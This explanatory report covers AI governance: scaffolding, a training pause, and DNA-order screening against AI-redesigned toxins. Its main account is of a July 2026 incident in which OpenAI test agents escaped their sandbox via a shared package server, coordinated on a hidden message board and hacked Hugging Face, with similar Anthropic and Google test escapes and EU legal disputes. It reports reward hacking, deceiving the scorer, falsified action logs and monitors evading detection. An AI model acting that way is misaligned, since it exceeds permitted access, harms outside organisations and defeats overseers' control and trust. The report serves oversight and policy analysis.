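Critics reply that a scaffold can only bring out what the base model makes possible. Most of the impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, have used models at or near the frontier. These critics think governments and companies should keep their attention on the strongest base models.

The puzzle results partly support the critics. On the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%, so changing the model added about 55 points. The adapted setup then added about 37 more, bringing the score to 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that comparing 7.8% with 99.9% mixes the two effects. Davidson and colleagues also found that some techniques worked only on sufficiently large models.

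Goemans and colleagues accept that the base model matters and want the other measures added to model-level governance. But they argue that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of ability, even if the strongest models still set the upper limit. The systems that scored above 70% in the ARC competition support this argument because they ran offline on modest hardware.

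The objection holds for the highest ability anyone can reach, but a release decision usually depends on whether a model can pass a particular danger threshold. A model just below the threshold may need only a modest scaffold to cross it, while one far below may never do so. Developers should therefore spend most of their elicitation effort on models close to the threshold, and can reasonably test much weaker ones less.

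### Would a pause build up a hardware overhang?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A common objection to such a pause is that chip makers would keep making chips. When the pause ended, developers could use all the new chips at once, and abilities that would have arrived gradually would arrive in one jump, leaving testers and defenders less time to adjust.

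Suppose the computing used for the largest training run normally triples every year. After a two-year pause in which chip production continued as before, a developer could train a model with nine times as much computing as the last one. A tenfold increase in computing adds 12 points on the invented hacking test, so the score would rise by more than 11 points at once, compared with almost 6 points in each of two ordinary years.

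Even so, the nine-times-larger model would come no earlier than it would without a pause. The pause removes the intermediate models, which would have given people practice and early warnings, but it also gives them two years without the more dangerous model. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how they use the time. Software companies could fix flaws, and researchers could measure the latent abilities of existing models, which they rarely have time to do before the next model replaces them.

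The jump might also be smaller than calculated. Companies buy chips partly to train new models, so a long pause could reduce investment in chips, although companies would still want them to run existing models. Developers would need time to prepare data and learn to manage a much larger training run. Governments could also limit the jump by raising the permitted amount of computing in steps or restricting chip production during the pause.

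A pause on training would not stop other kinds of progress. People would keep improving scaffolds, and the growing supply of chips would let them run more copies of existing models for longer. Davidson and colleagues point out that monitoring large training runs would not detect these cheap improvements.

Nobody has tried such a pause, so the size of the jump is a guess. The argument is strongest against a long pause that does not cover chips and ends all at once. It is much weaker against a six-month pause, because computing power would less than double in that time at the assumed rate.

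## Dual-use biology: screening DNA orders as well as AI requests

An AI model can attack a computer network by itself, but a person has to turn its design for a toxin or virus into physical material, which often means ordering custom-made DNA from a company. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, said on a Microsoft Research podcast that this step is a place for safeguards, with no equally clear counterpart in computer security. She co-wrote a study in *Science* in October 2025 that tested whether one such safeguard still worked against proteins redesigned with AI.

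### How suppliers check orders

Proteins carry out most functions in living cells. Each is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acids. The order of the amino acids determines the shape the chain folds into, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. DNA carries the instructions for building the chain. A scientist who wants to study a new protein can send its DNA sequence to a supplier such as Twist Bioscience, which makes the DNA and ships it within days.

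Before filling an order, many DNA suppliers compare the sequence with those of known toxins and pathogens and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* calls synthetic DNA the most promising place to intervene, because an order reveals what someone wants and who they are. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists built a virus chemically and companies began to worry about misuse. More than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries now develop common practices through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

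Screening software mostly looks for similarity to sequences found in nature, a similarity that AI design tools can avoid. A chain of 300 amino acids, about the average length of a protein, has 20³⁰⁰ possible sequences, or roughly 10³⁹⁰. Among these, a design tool may find one that folds like a known toxin but is too different in sequence for the software to detect.

### The protein-redesign study

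In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to redesign a well-known toxin, producing thousands of variants. They asked two large DNA suppliers, Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies, to run the variants through their screening software. Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reported that up to 100% of the variants escaped detection.

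The researchers told only a few trusted people in government and industry about the result, as security experts do with an unpatched software flaw. According to Wittmann, the major screening systems had a first patch within two weeks. To check whether the patch worked for other proteins, the team then generated about 76,000 variants of 72 proteins, of which 62 were toxins and ten came from viruses.

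Nobody could safely make and test so many variants, so the researchers used a computer to predict each one's shape. They scored how reliable the prediction was and how closely the shape matched the original. Variants that scored well on both were the most likely to work, so it was most important for the software to catch them.

Before the patches, the software flagged nearly all the original proteins, but products differed greatly on the variants judged most likely to work, and some flagged hardly any of them. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the patched products caught 97% of these variants on average. Some products may have caught fewer, and the figure leaves out variants that the team judged less likely to work. In July 2024 the team told the consortium's members about the flaw and where to get the updated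 software.

### What the study did not test

The team made none of the proteins, so it doesn't know how many of the variants would have been harmful. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* noted that they may not have kept their function. The 3% that the patched software missed look plausible in computer analysis, but some or all of them might do nothing. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues studied this question with harmless stand-in proteins in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, because the severity of the flaw was unclear without laboratory tests.

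The study also tested only software, not how well suppliers check their customers, which matters because a suspicious buyer can place an order that looks harmless. False alarms are much more common. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist, said that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins, so almost every flagged order must come from a legitimate scientist, just as most alerts on a chat service concern innocent users. Suppliers therefore need people who can follow up an alert rather than simply refuse the order.

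The design tools in the study were about two years old when the paper came out. Diggans would like someone to repeat the test every six months.

The tools in the study varied a known protein, so screeners could respond by searching more flexibly for relatives of known proteins. Future tools could cause a harder problem if they could design a harmful protein without starting from a known one, because screeners might then have nothing similar to compare it with. Able, Alexanian and colleagues argue in *Beyond Sequence Similarity* for screening by function, meaning what a sequence does. But the screening software would then have to predict what an unfamiliar protein does, which is close to the problem protein designers are still trying to solve.

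### How the researchers released their data

The team extended the study in about two months but took well over a year to decide what to publish. Some advisers wanted full openness so that people could build defences, while others thought such details should never be public. When the researchers submitted a version with sensitive parts left out, the reviewers for *Science* asked for some of them.

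The team restricted access to three kinds of material, sorted by how much each might help someone who wanted to do harm: the redesigned sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the software had flagged, and the code that produced the sequences. They considered how much publishing each would add to what a person could already do with the open tools, which let them publish more than they had included in their first draft.

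IBBIS decides who gets the restricted material. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* adds that successful applicants sign agreements with non-disclosure terms, and that IBBIS can release material once the risk has fallen. Rejected applicants learn why and can reply. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment so that the scheme would not depend on yearly fundraising.

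This arrangement resembles Anthropic's vetting of security professionals, but an approved scientist receives a file, and IBBIS can't monitor its use afterwards the way a company can monitor a model it hosts. The scheme also can't stop someone skilled from rebuilding the code with public tools, so it mainly keeps the code from people who couldn't rebuild it themselves.

### Why filters on chat models cover only part of the risk

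Classifiers like those on Claude Fable 5 can block requests to a chat model for help with a dangerous experiment, but they affect biological design tools only if the user reaches those tools through the same service. Biological design tools are AI models that work with biological material such as protein sequences and shapes. *Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating future pandemics* (Wang, Huot and colleagues, 2026) describes one type, the protein language model, which learns from millions of natural sequences and can then generate and improve proteins with little human input.

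Many of these tools are small enough for a university group to build, and academics often publish them so that others can check and extend the work. The developers can't then take back the copies, as with any open-weight model, published paper or data set.

Few biological AI models have documented safeguards. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Homology Trap* (2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 1,196 such models in February 2026, of which 3.2%, about 38, had documented safeguards and 2.5% had a documented risk assessment. Among models other than chat-type language models, 1.4% had safeguards. These figures overstate the danger, since many biological models could hardly help anyone do harm and don't need safeguards. But about a fifth of the models were modified versions of earlier ones, so a developer's decision to leave out safeguards can also affect later models.

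Filters are also harder to design for proteins than for text or pictures. Wittmann pointed out that a person can look at a generated image and decide whether a model should have made it, but nobody can do that with a string of amino acids. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, says on its blog that it has developed a check on what users enter into a protein design tool. The check could work well on a tool that a university hosts, but someone with a downloaded copy could probably remove it.

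### Who can act at each step

Wittmann would rather put safeguards throughout the system than rely on the model. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* gives a reason: design software poses no risk until somebody makes the protein. Several groups can act before then.

| Step | Who controls it | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers, and whoever holds the data | Leave out or restrict data on dangerous pathogens | Much of it is already public |
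| Design tools | Universities and companies | Vet users, keep logs, refuse some inputs | Little effect on downloaded copies |
| Publication | Researchers and journals | Release sensitive details only to vetted scientists | Others may repeat the work |
| Funding | Governments, charities and investors | Refuse dangerous projects and set conditions | Each funder controls only its own money |
| DNA orders | Suppliers and makers of DNA synthesisers | Check sequences and customers | Some suppliers do not take part |
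| Laboratories | Employers, safety officers and regulators | Approve experiments and secure dangerous material | Secret work escapes inspection |

Restricting training data may offer more control than the table suggests. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* explains that scientists have collected plenty of biological sequences and structures, but the models are still limited by a shortage of data on what these do. If the most sensitive data of this kind do not exist yet, their producers can decide who gets them before anyone publishes a copy. Restricting access would hinder vaccine and drug researchers, who need the same data.

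### United States rules on DNA orders

Screening of DNA orders was voluntary in the United States for most of its history. The government issued guidance in 2010, and in 2024 it told scientists with federal life-science grants to buy only from suppliers that screened. An executive order of May 2025 called for a replacement with stronger enforcement. The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

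NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy's requirements. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, confirm who its customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy exempts the shortest sequences and takes full effect in October 2027.

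The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory without an outside supplier. Apart from limited offline use, new machines must run only jobs that verified software has authorised. This builds a deployment control into the hardware that works without the manufacturer present. Older machines remain in use, however, and the government only encourages manufacturers to buy them back.

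These duties apply only to recipients of federal money. An institution that breaks them can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A supplier that sells only to privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can ignore the policy and save the cost of screening.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US issues new rules on synthetic DNA") (王, 2026) reported that Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get the money for its new work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hoped that suppliers would respond by screening every customer. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could require this. NTI wants legislators to merge the bills and extend screening to all suppliers, and major American synthesis companies have endorsed a law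 for the whole market. Responsible firms have a commercial reason to want such a law, because they now compete with firms that skip the checks.

Monrad and colleagues (2026), of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, want more than 80% of DNA and synthesiser companies to screen orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% refers to the companies that screen, just meeting both targets would mean that 72% of all companies screened and passed the test. The other 28% might account for a much smaller share of sales, but even a small supplier could fill a dangerous order.

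### Rules in Europe, and on research and data

The European Union and the United Kingdom also started with voluntary screening. In October 2024 the UK government issued guidance that asked suppliers to screen but did not legally require it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers to screen orders and customers. The Act cannot bind anyone until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

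American rules may reach European suppliers sooner. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that requirements for selling to the US market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. A European company that wants orders from American universities would have to meet the American standard, though it could still apply a different standard to its other customers.

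Oversight of dangerous research also depends heavily on funding. A US policy dated 20 July 2026 bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Gain-of-function work gives an organism new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026) describes new duties to review, certify, monitor and report on federally funded work. *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (Nextgov, 2026) adds that the policy rules out international research without proper oversight. Like the screening policy, this policy does not directly bind a company that pays for its own experiments.

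Laws on dangerous material apply more widely. American law requires laboratories to register before they keep certain pathogens and toxins, whoever pays for the work. British laboratories must notify the government under an anti-terrorism law of 2001, and EU law requires employers to protect workers from dangerous organisms. These laws are binding, but they cover only physical material, so a person who has only a digital design does not have to register it.

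Binding rules on biological data mostly protect the people the data describe. Data-protection law in the EU and the UK treats genetic information as sensitive, and since April 2025 the United States has restricted bulk transfers of human genetic data to China, Russia and several other countries. Privacy law does little to control data about pathogens, which can be dangerous without identifying anybody. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that private organisations in the United States have no duty to put their data in national repositories and are responsible for keeping them secure. The tiers that IBBIS runs are voluntary.

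### How much AI helps novices and experts

A randomised trial in the summer of 2025 gives the most direct evidence on whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation, asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt tasks that resembled steps in virus research. Some could use AI chat models and the internet, and the others only the internet. Just 5.2% of the AI group completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

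The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a moderate disadvantage to more than double the chance of success. The trial is good evidence that the chat models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. It doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and it provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

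The models had already outscored most specialists on written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and other researchers published in April 2025, covers practical laboratory problems. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their expertise, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The contrast with the trial suggests that novices lacked something other than answers, perhaps knowledge of what to ask or the manual skill that comes from practice.

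Experts can probably get more from AI because they can judge its suggestions and test them. The protein study shows how quickly two specialists could generate thousands of candidates, but it doesn't measure how much closer these would bring anyone to a working weapon. According to the National Academies, scientists still need laboratory tests to find out whether a designed molecule works, and they have limited control over what the design tools produce. Wittmann said in 2025 that researchers were a long way from being able to ask for a protein by describing what it should do. Progress on that would help drug designers most, but it would also make similarity-based screening less useful.

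### The case against tight restrictions

Scientists who work on vaccines and treatments need to study dangerous proteins and viruses. If a filter blocks their questions, or a data set takes months to obtain, the delay can also lead to deaths. Anthropic's first biology filters on Fable 5, for example, caught many low-risk questions. Flagship Pioneering's *Guiding AI Toward Its Potential in Biology* argues against restrictions fixed in advance, because nobody yet understands the field well enough to know which ones would help. Flagship would gain from lighter rules because it creates and invests in biotechnology companies, but it is right about the uncertainty.

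Openness also helps defenders. Alexanian said that protein designers found the study more convincing than earlier warnings because it contained data. The suppliers could fix their software only because the researchers showed them the variants. Wittmann hoped that presenting a solution along with the problem would prevent a "knee-jerk reaction" against useful tools.

These arguments apply most strongly to broad limits on questions, tools and data, which affect everyone who works in the field. They apply less to screening DNA orders, because most customers never order anything dangerous and those who do so for a good reason can explain it. Screening still has drawbacks. Esvelt expects the new American policy to give university biosafety officers much more work, and Monrad and colleagues made cheap, easy access for legitimate customers one of their targets for 2030.

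Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one of many measures. She wants more money for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences against pandemics, which would help whether an outbreak came from a laboratory or from nature.

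## Harm before any release: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated computing environment and hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had not released and did not intend to. No customer had asked for the attack, so there was no account to ban. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that might have blocked the agents, because it wanted to measure their full ability.

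OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk, examined the agents' records independently.

### A hacking test without the usual safeguards

ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, measures how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

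OpenAI ran the agents without the classifiers that block hacking requests in its products, because with the classifiers on, a low score might have reflected them rather than the model. The agents also lacked the products' standing instructions to stay within bounds, and no second model reviewed their risky actions. Some agents could reason for far longer than a customer's agent can.

OpenAI relied on the sandbox to contain the agents. The agents had no direct connection to the internet and were not supposed to communicate with each other, but they all downloaded software packages from the same internal server. Once they found ways to misuse that server, they could communicate through it and use it to get out of the sandbox.

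The main model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models. OpenAI had trained the main model to persist with long tasks and to work with other agents, and only a few employees used it, for research. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity according to Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

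### Early signs in May and June

The agents had begun to misuse the package server two months earlier, during training. On 8 May an agent needed files from the internet to complete a spreadsheet, but it could not reach the internet. It tried to get online by attacking the server and failed. On 12 May another agent needed a file it did not have, so it left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes, added their own, and came to use the server as a message board.

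By 26 May agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board. A team at OpenAI noticed some of the messages and some of the forbidden internet access at about that time, but training continued.

In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff who investigated traced the activity to the test and its message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents carried on for another week, until their heavy use made the server fail.

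OpenAI then discovered how far the agents had got. It took the server offline, closed the routes it knew about and told the software's maker about the flaw. But the leaders of its incident response did not yet understand that agents had been cooperating through the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to reach the internet.

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of these signs. In June, its monitoring had at least got an alert to a person who could have stopped the test. That person's colleagues had no rule for stopping a test when agents seize a server and leave each other messages. The company is now writing such rules.

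### The breach and its discovery

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board |
| 10 | An agent finds login credentials that 14 Hugging Face accounts had left exposed online |
| 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has hacked it |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
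| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents that are attacking its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face breach and informs the company |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |
| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model |

The agents used the exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands on 41 of the workers that process data sets for the company's users. They also downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one worker to administrator-level access to several groups of machines. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or roughly one every 12 seconds. The agents also used stolen or exposed credentials on four other platforms.

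OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The alert on 19 July, six days after the breach had ended, concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Investigators following it up found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already noticed the intrusion on its own and contacted the FBI.

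OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, since they ran on its servers and it had records of their reasoning. It ended the test within hours of understanding what had happened. Anthropic used the same kind of control to cut off the spies who used Claude Code in 2025. In both cases, organisations had already lost data by the time the company acted.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

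According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym had never been solved by any model. Some are probably impossible, because not every software flaw can be turned into an attack and it is hard to tell in advance which ones can. The test's creators had warned about this. But testers cannot remove every unsolved task, because some may only be very hard, and a test of maximum ability needs tasks that earlier models could not do.

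Agents with these tasks had no legitimate way to succeed, or none they could find, and many looked for another way. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

Not every model would attack another company when given an impossible task, but the main model's training had taught it to keep trying. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work. Training had also rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program it was not allowed to see. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received full credit. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, which the website did not let it set. It took control of the computer it was working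 on and changed the time, and training rewarded that too.

Researchers call this reward hacking: a model earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI says it occurs in all current frontier language models, and its report links to work by the UK's AI Security Institute on cheating in tests. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common as training went on. The models had also learned in training to leave notes for other agents, probably because OpenAI had rewarded models for cooperating through an official tool.

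The agents were trying to pass the test. The independent investigators found that they broke into Hugging Face even though they knew this was outside their task. OpenAI describes the break-in as a search for solutions online, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a general way to produce the flags. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to deceive it.

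If METR is right, the attack gained the agents nothing, because the scorer would have accepted their flags. METR's account is more detailed on this question, drawing on about 1,300 records of what agents did and how they reasoned. A model's written reasoning can omit or misdescribe its motives, but here hundreds of agents gave similar reasons.

### What the independent investigators found

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that they divided up work and did things that no single agent could have done. Some deliberately risked failing their own task to get information for the others. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others.

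Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the records contained at least one false entry, although all the false entries the investigators saw were small trials that a reader would easily notice. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people and were instead trying to fool an automatic scorer. This is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but a more developed method of falsifying records would also fool human readers.

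The investigation had narrow limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company decided which period and questions they could examine, and it could remove confidential information from their report. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The records were too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents. METR acknowledges that it had to consider whether its wording might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but it stands by its conclusions. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so the investigation did not check the company's claims about them.

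### Would the product safeguards have worked?

OpenAI later tested its models on ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions that customers get in Codex, its programming product. With this setup, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its level in the original test conditions.

The company also replayed records of the incident through its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks actions needing special permission before an agent carries them out. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. The classifiers that screen customers' requests would have flagged the hacking tasks.

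These results suggest that deployment controls do more than keep out malicious users. The same model can be far more or less dangerous depending on its instructions, its tools and who or what reviews its actions. OpenAI had such controls but did not use them where its most persistent model was doing its riskiest work.

The experiments are much weaker evidence that the controls would have prevented the breach. OpenAI made the comparison itself after the breach, when it knew which behaviour to look for. It calls the experiments preliminary and does not say how many it ran. It also says that the tendency "can drop" by a factor of more than 100, but not how much it usually drops.

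Even a reliable hundredfold reduction would leave about seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack, and that might be too many. In July, one agent discovered a method and hundreds of others copied it within hours, so seven might still have found a way in. But with so few agents willing to break the rules, the message board might never have grown large enough for them to organise an attack. OpenAI's figures do not settle this, because they measure the behaviour of individual agents and the harm came from a group.

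The replay has a similar weakness, because the agents in the records had not faced a reviewer. They spent days looking for ways around other obstacles, so if a reviewer had stopped them, they might have tried something it did not recognise. A flag also helps only if it stops the action or leads somebody to stop it. After the alert on 27 June, staff investigated but let the run continue.

OpenAI also could not have used every product safeguard in this test. A classifier that blocks hacking would have blocked all of ExploitGym. The reviewer is more promising because it could, in principle, let an agent attack only its assigned target. The standing instructions fall between the two because they may make an agent keep to the rules, but might also make it so cautious that it scores below the model's real ability.

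OpenAI has since extended several controls from its products to its research. It has cut back the internet connections of its research computers and put high-risk tests behind separate layers of isolation. Automatic monitors now read the reasoning of models during training and testing. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious, and staff should pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but this too is the company's own estimate, made in hindsight.

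### Test escapes at Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which a model had broken into an outside organisation's live systems. CyberScoop reports that the incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, all conducted with the same outside testing company, Irregular.

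According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so Claude did not have to break out of it. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model that Anthropic did not plan to release. They had been doing capture-the-flag hacking exercises, like those in ExploitGym.

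Google announced a similar case on 18 September. Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) reports that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after finding information online and guessing credentials. It mistook these systems for part of the test. OpenAI's agents had identified Hugging Face as outside their test, so better instructions about a test's limits might have helped Google more than OpenAI.

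Soares also reports that in an earlier incident, in May, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public service that distributes software. The European Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report that the AI Act requires for that incident.

All these cases were discovered because companies looked for them or a victim noticed. Anthropic found three incidents only after a rival's disclosure prompted it to search. Companies that have not searched may have had similar incidents without knowing it, so the total is unknown. The rate of one in 23,500 covers only what Anthropic found in its own tests.

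### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law that might apply. According to Nemko, a company that tests and certifies products, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the models and the computers they run on. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

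The Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the breach. As Tech Policy Press explains, it can now investigate, order a company to correct a problem and impose fines. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. A further regulation, described on the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, took effect on 10 August. It sets out how companies must give the Commission access to a model for testing and how proceedings that may end in a fine should run.

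However, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is "placed on the market or put into service" (quoted by Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI). A separate exemption covers models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research.

### Arguments over the research exemption

Some lawyers think the exemption plainly covers the summer's incidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law never envisaged agents escaping from tests (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one the company had put into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, argued more broadly to Soares that the AI Act is product legislation,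 built around the moment when a product reaches the market, which these models had formally never done.

The Commission argues that the duties start much earlier, and told Soares that they run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. But an unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, though it could do so if a model escaped and then affected the EU market. The Commission compares this situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected some of its customers in the EU.

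Before any of the incidents, Pistillo (2025) argued in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act can cover a model that a company uses internally, partly because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the Union. On his reading, the Act does not cover work before internal deployment, such as testing, or models developed and deployed solely for scientific research. He treated the whole matter as an open question, and it is especially uncertain for general-purpose models.

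His distinctions make the case against OpenAI look weaker for the main model than for GPT-5.6. OpenAI was testing the main model and used it only for research, and nobody intended to sell it, so the exemptions fit it well. The duty to manage risks over a model's whole life is also hard to apply to it, because that duty covers only models that fall under the Act. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 by August, and if it was already on the EU market in July, an exemption for work before a model reaches the market would not obviously apply. But GPT-5.6 did only a small part of the damage. The same question arises for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic sells.

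The wording of the exemption supports the companies, although the purpose of the law supports the Commission. If everything before release were exempt, the rules would not cover the least protected use of the most capable models, and a company could avoid them permanently by never releasing a model. If nothing were exempt, the Commission could have to supervise ordinary experiments that affect nobody outside the laboratory. The Commission's position is that the Act applies when there is an effect on the EU market. This avoids both problems, but it has little basis in the wording of the exemption and allows the Commission to act only after somebody has been harmed.

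### From information requests to possible investigations

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in Dublin on 14 October that its AI Office had asked companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. She did not name the companies, but Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received such requests. Both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the questions include whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

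The European Commission also consulted its independent scientific panel, which it says held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents. Bot Mutiny says panel members warned that leading laboratories were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' answers. Neither company has been found to have broken the law. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

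People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That case would be stronger than one about the escape alone, because it would concern what the company did beforehand. OpenAI had seen agents take over a server in late June and restarted its tests on 7 July. The Commission could ask what risk assessment supported the decision to restart. It would still have to show that the duty to assess risks applied to a model that was being tested.

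If a case succeeded, the Commission would still have to work out what to order. Its strongest measure is to remove a model from the EU market, which would have no effect on a model that was never on that market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down the model and now used another. He would rather regulators specified what companies must change, for example by restricting models' internet access until the companies have fixed the safety problems. He also suggests checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic are keeping the promises they made in signing the EU's code of practice, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident.

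Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks that the Commission has enough legal power but that its AI Office needs more money, expertise and political support. He wants clearer rules and fines large enough to deter companies. The dispute over RubyGems will be an early sign of how far the Commission is willing to go, because its view that OpenAI should have reported the incident implies that the duty to report covers escapes from tests.

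Other laws apply whether or not a company has released its model. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law over the Hugging Face breach, and that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Such laws usually punish people who knowingly enter a system without permission, and OpenAI says its agents' actions were unintended. In the EU, a company sued for damage can argue that its product left its control against the company's will. Gori asks whether that argument should be enough for an AI developer, or whether courts should examine what the company did to prevent the escape. The US Federal Trade Commission has also demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

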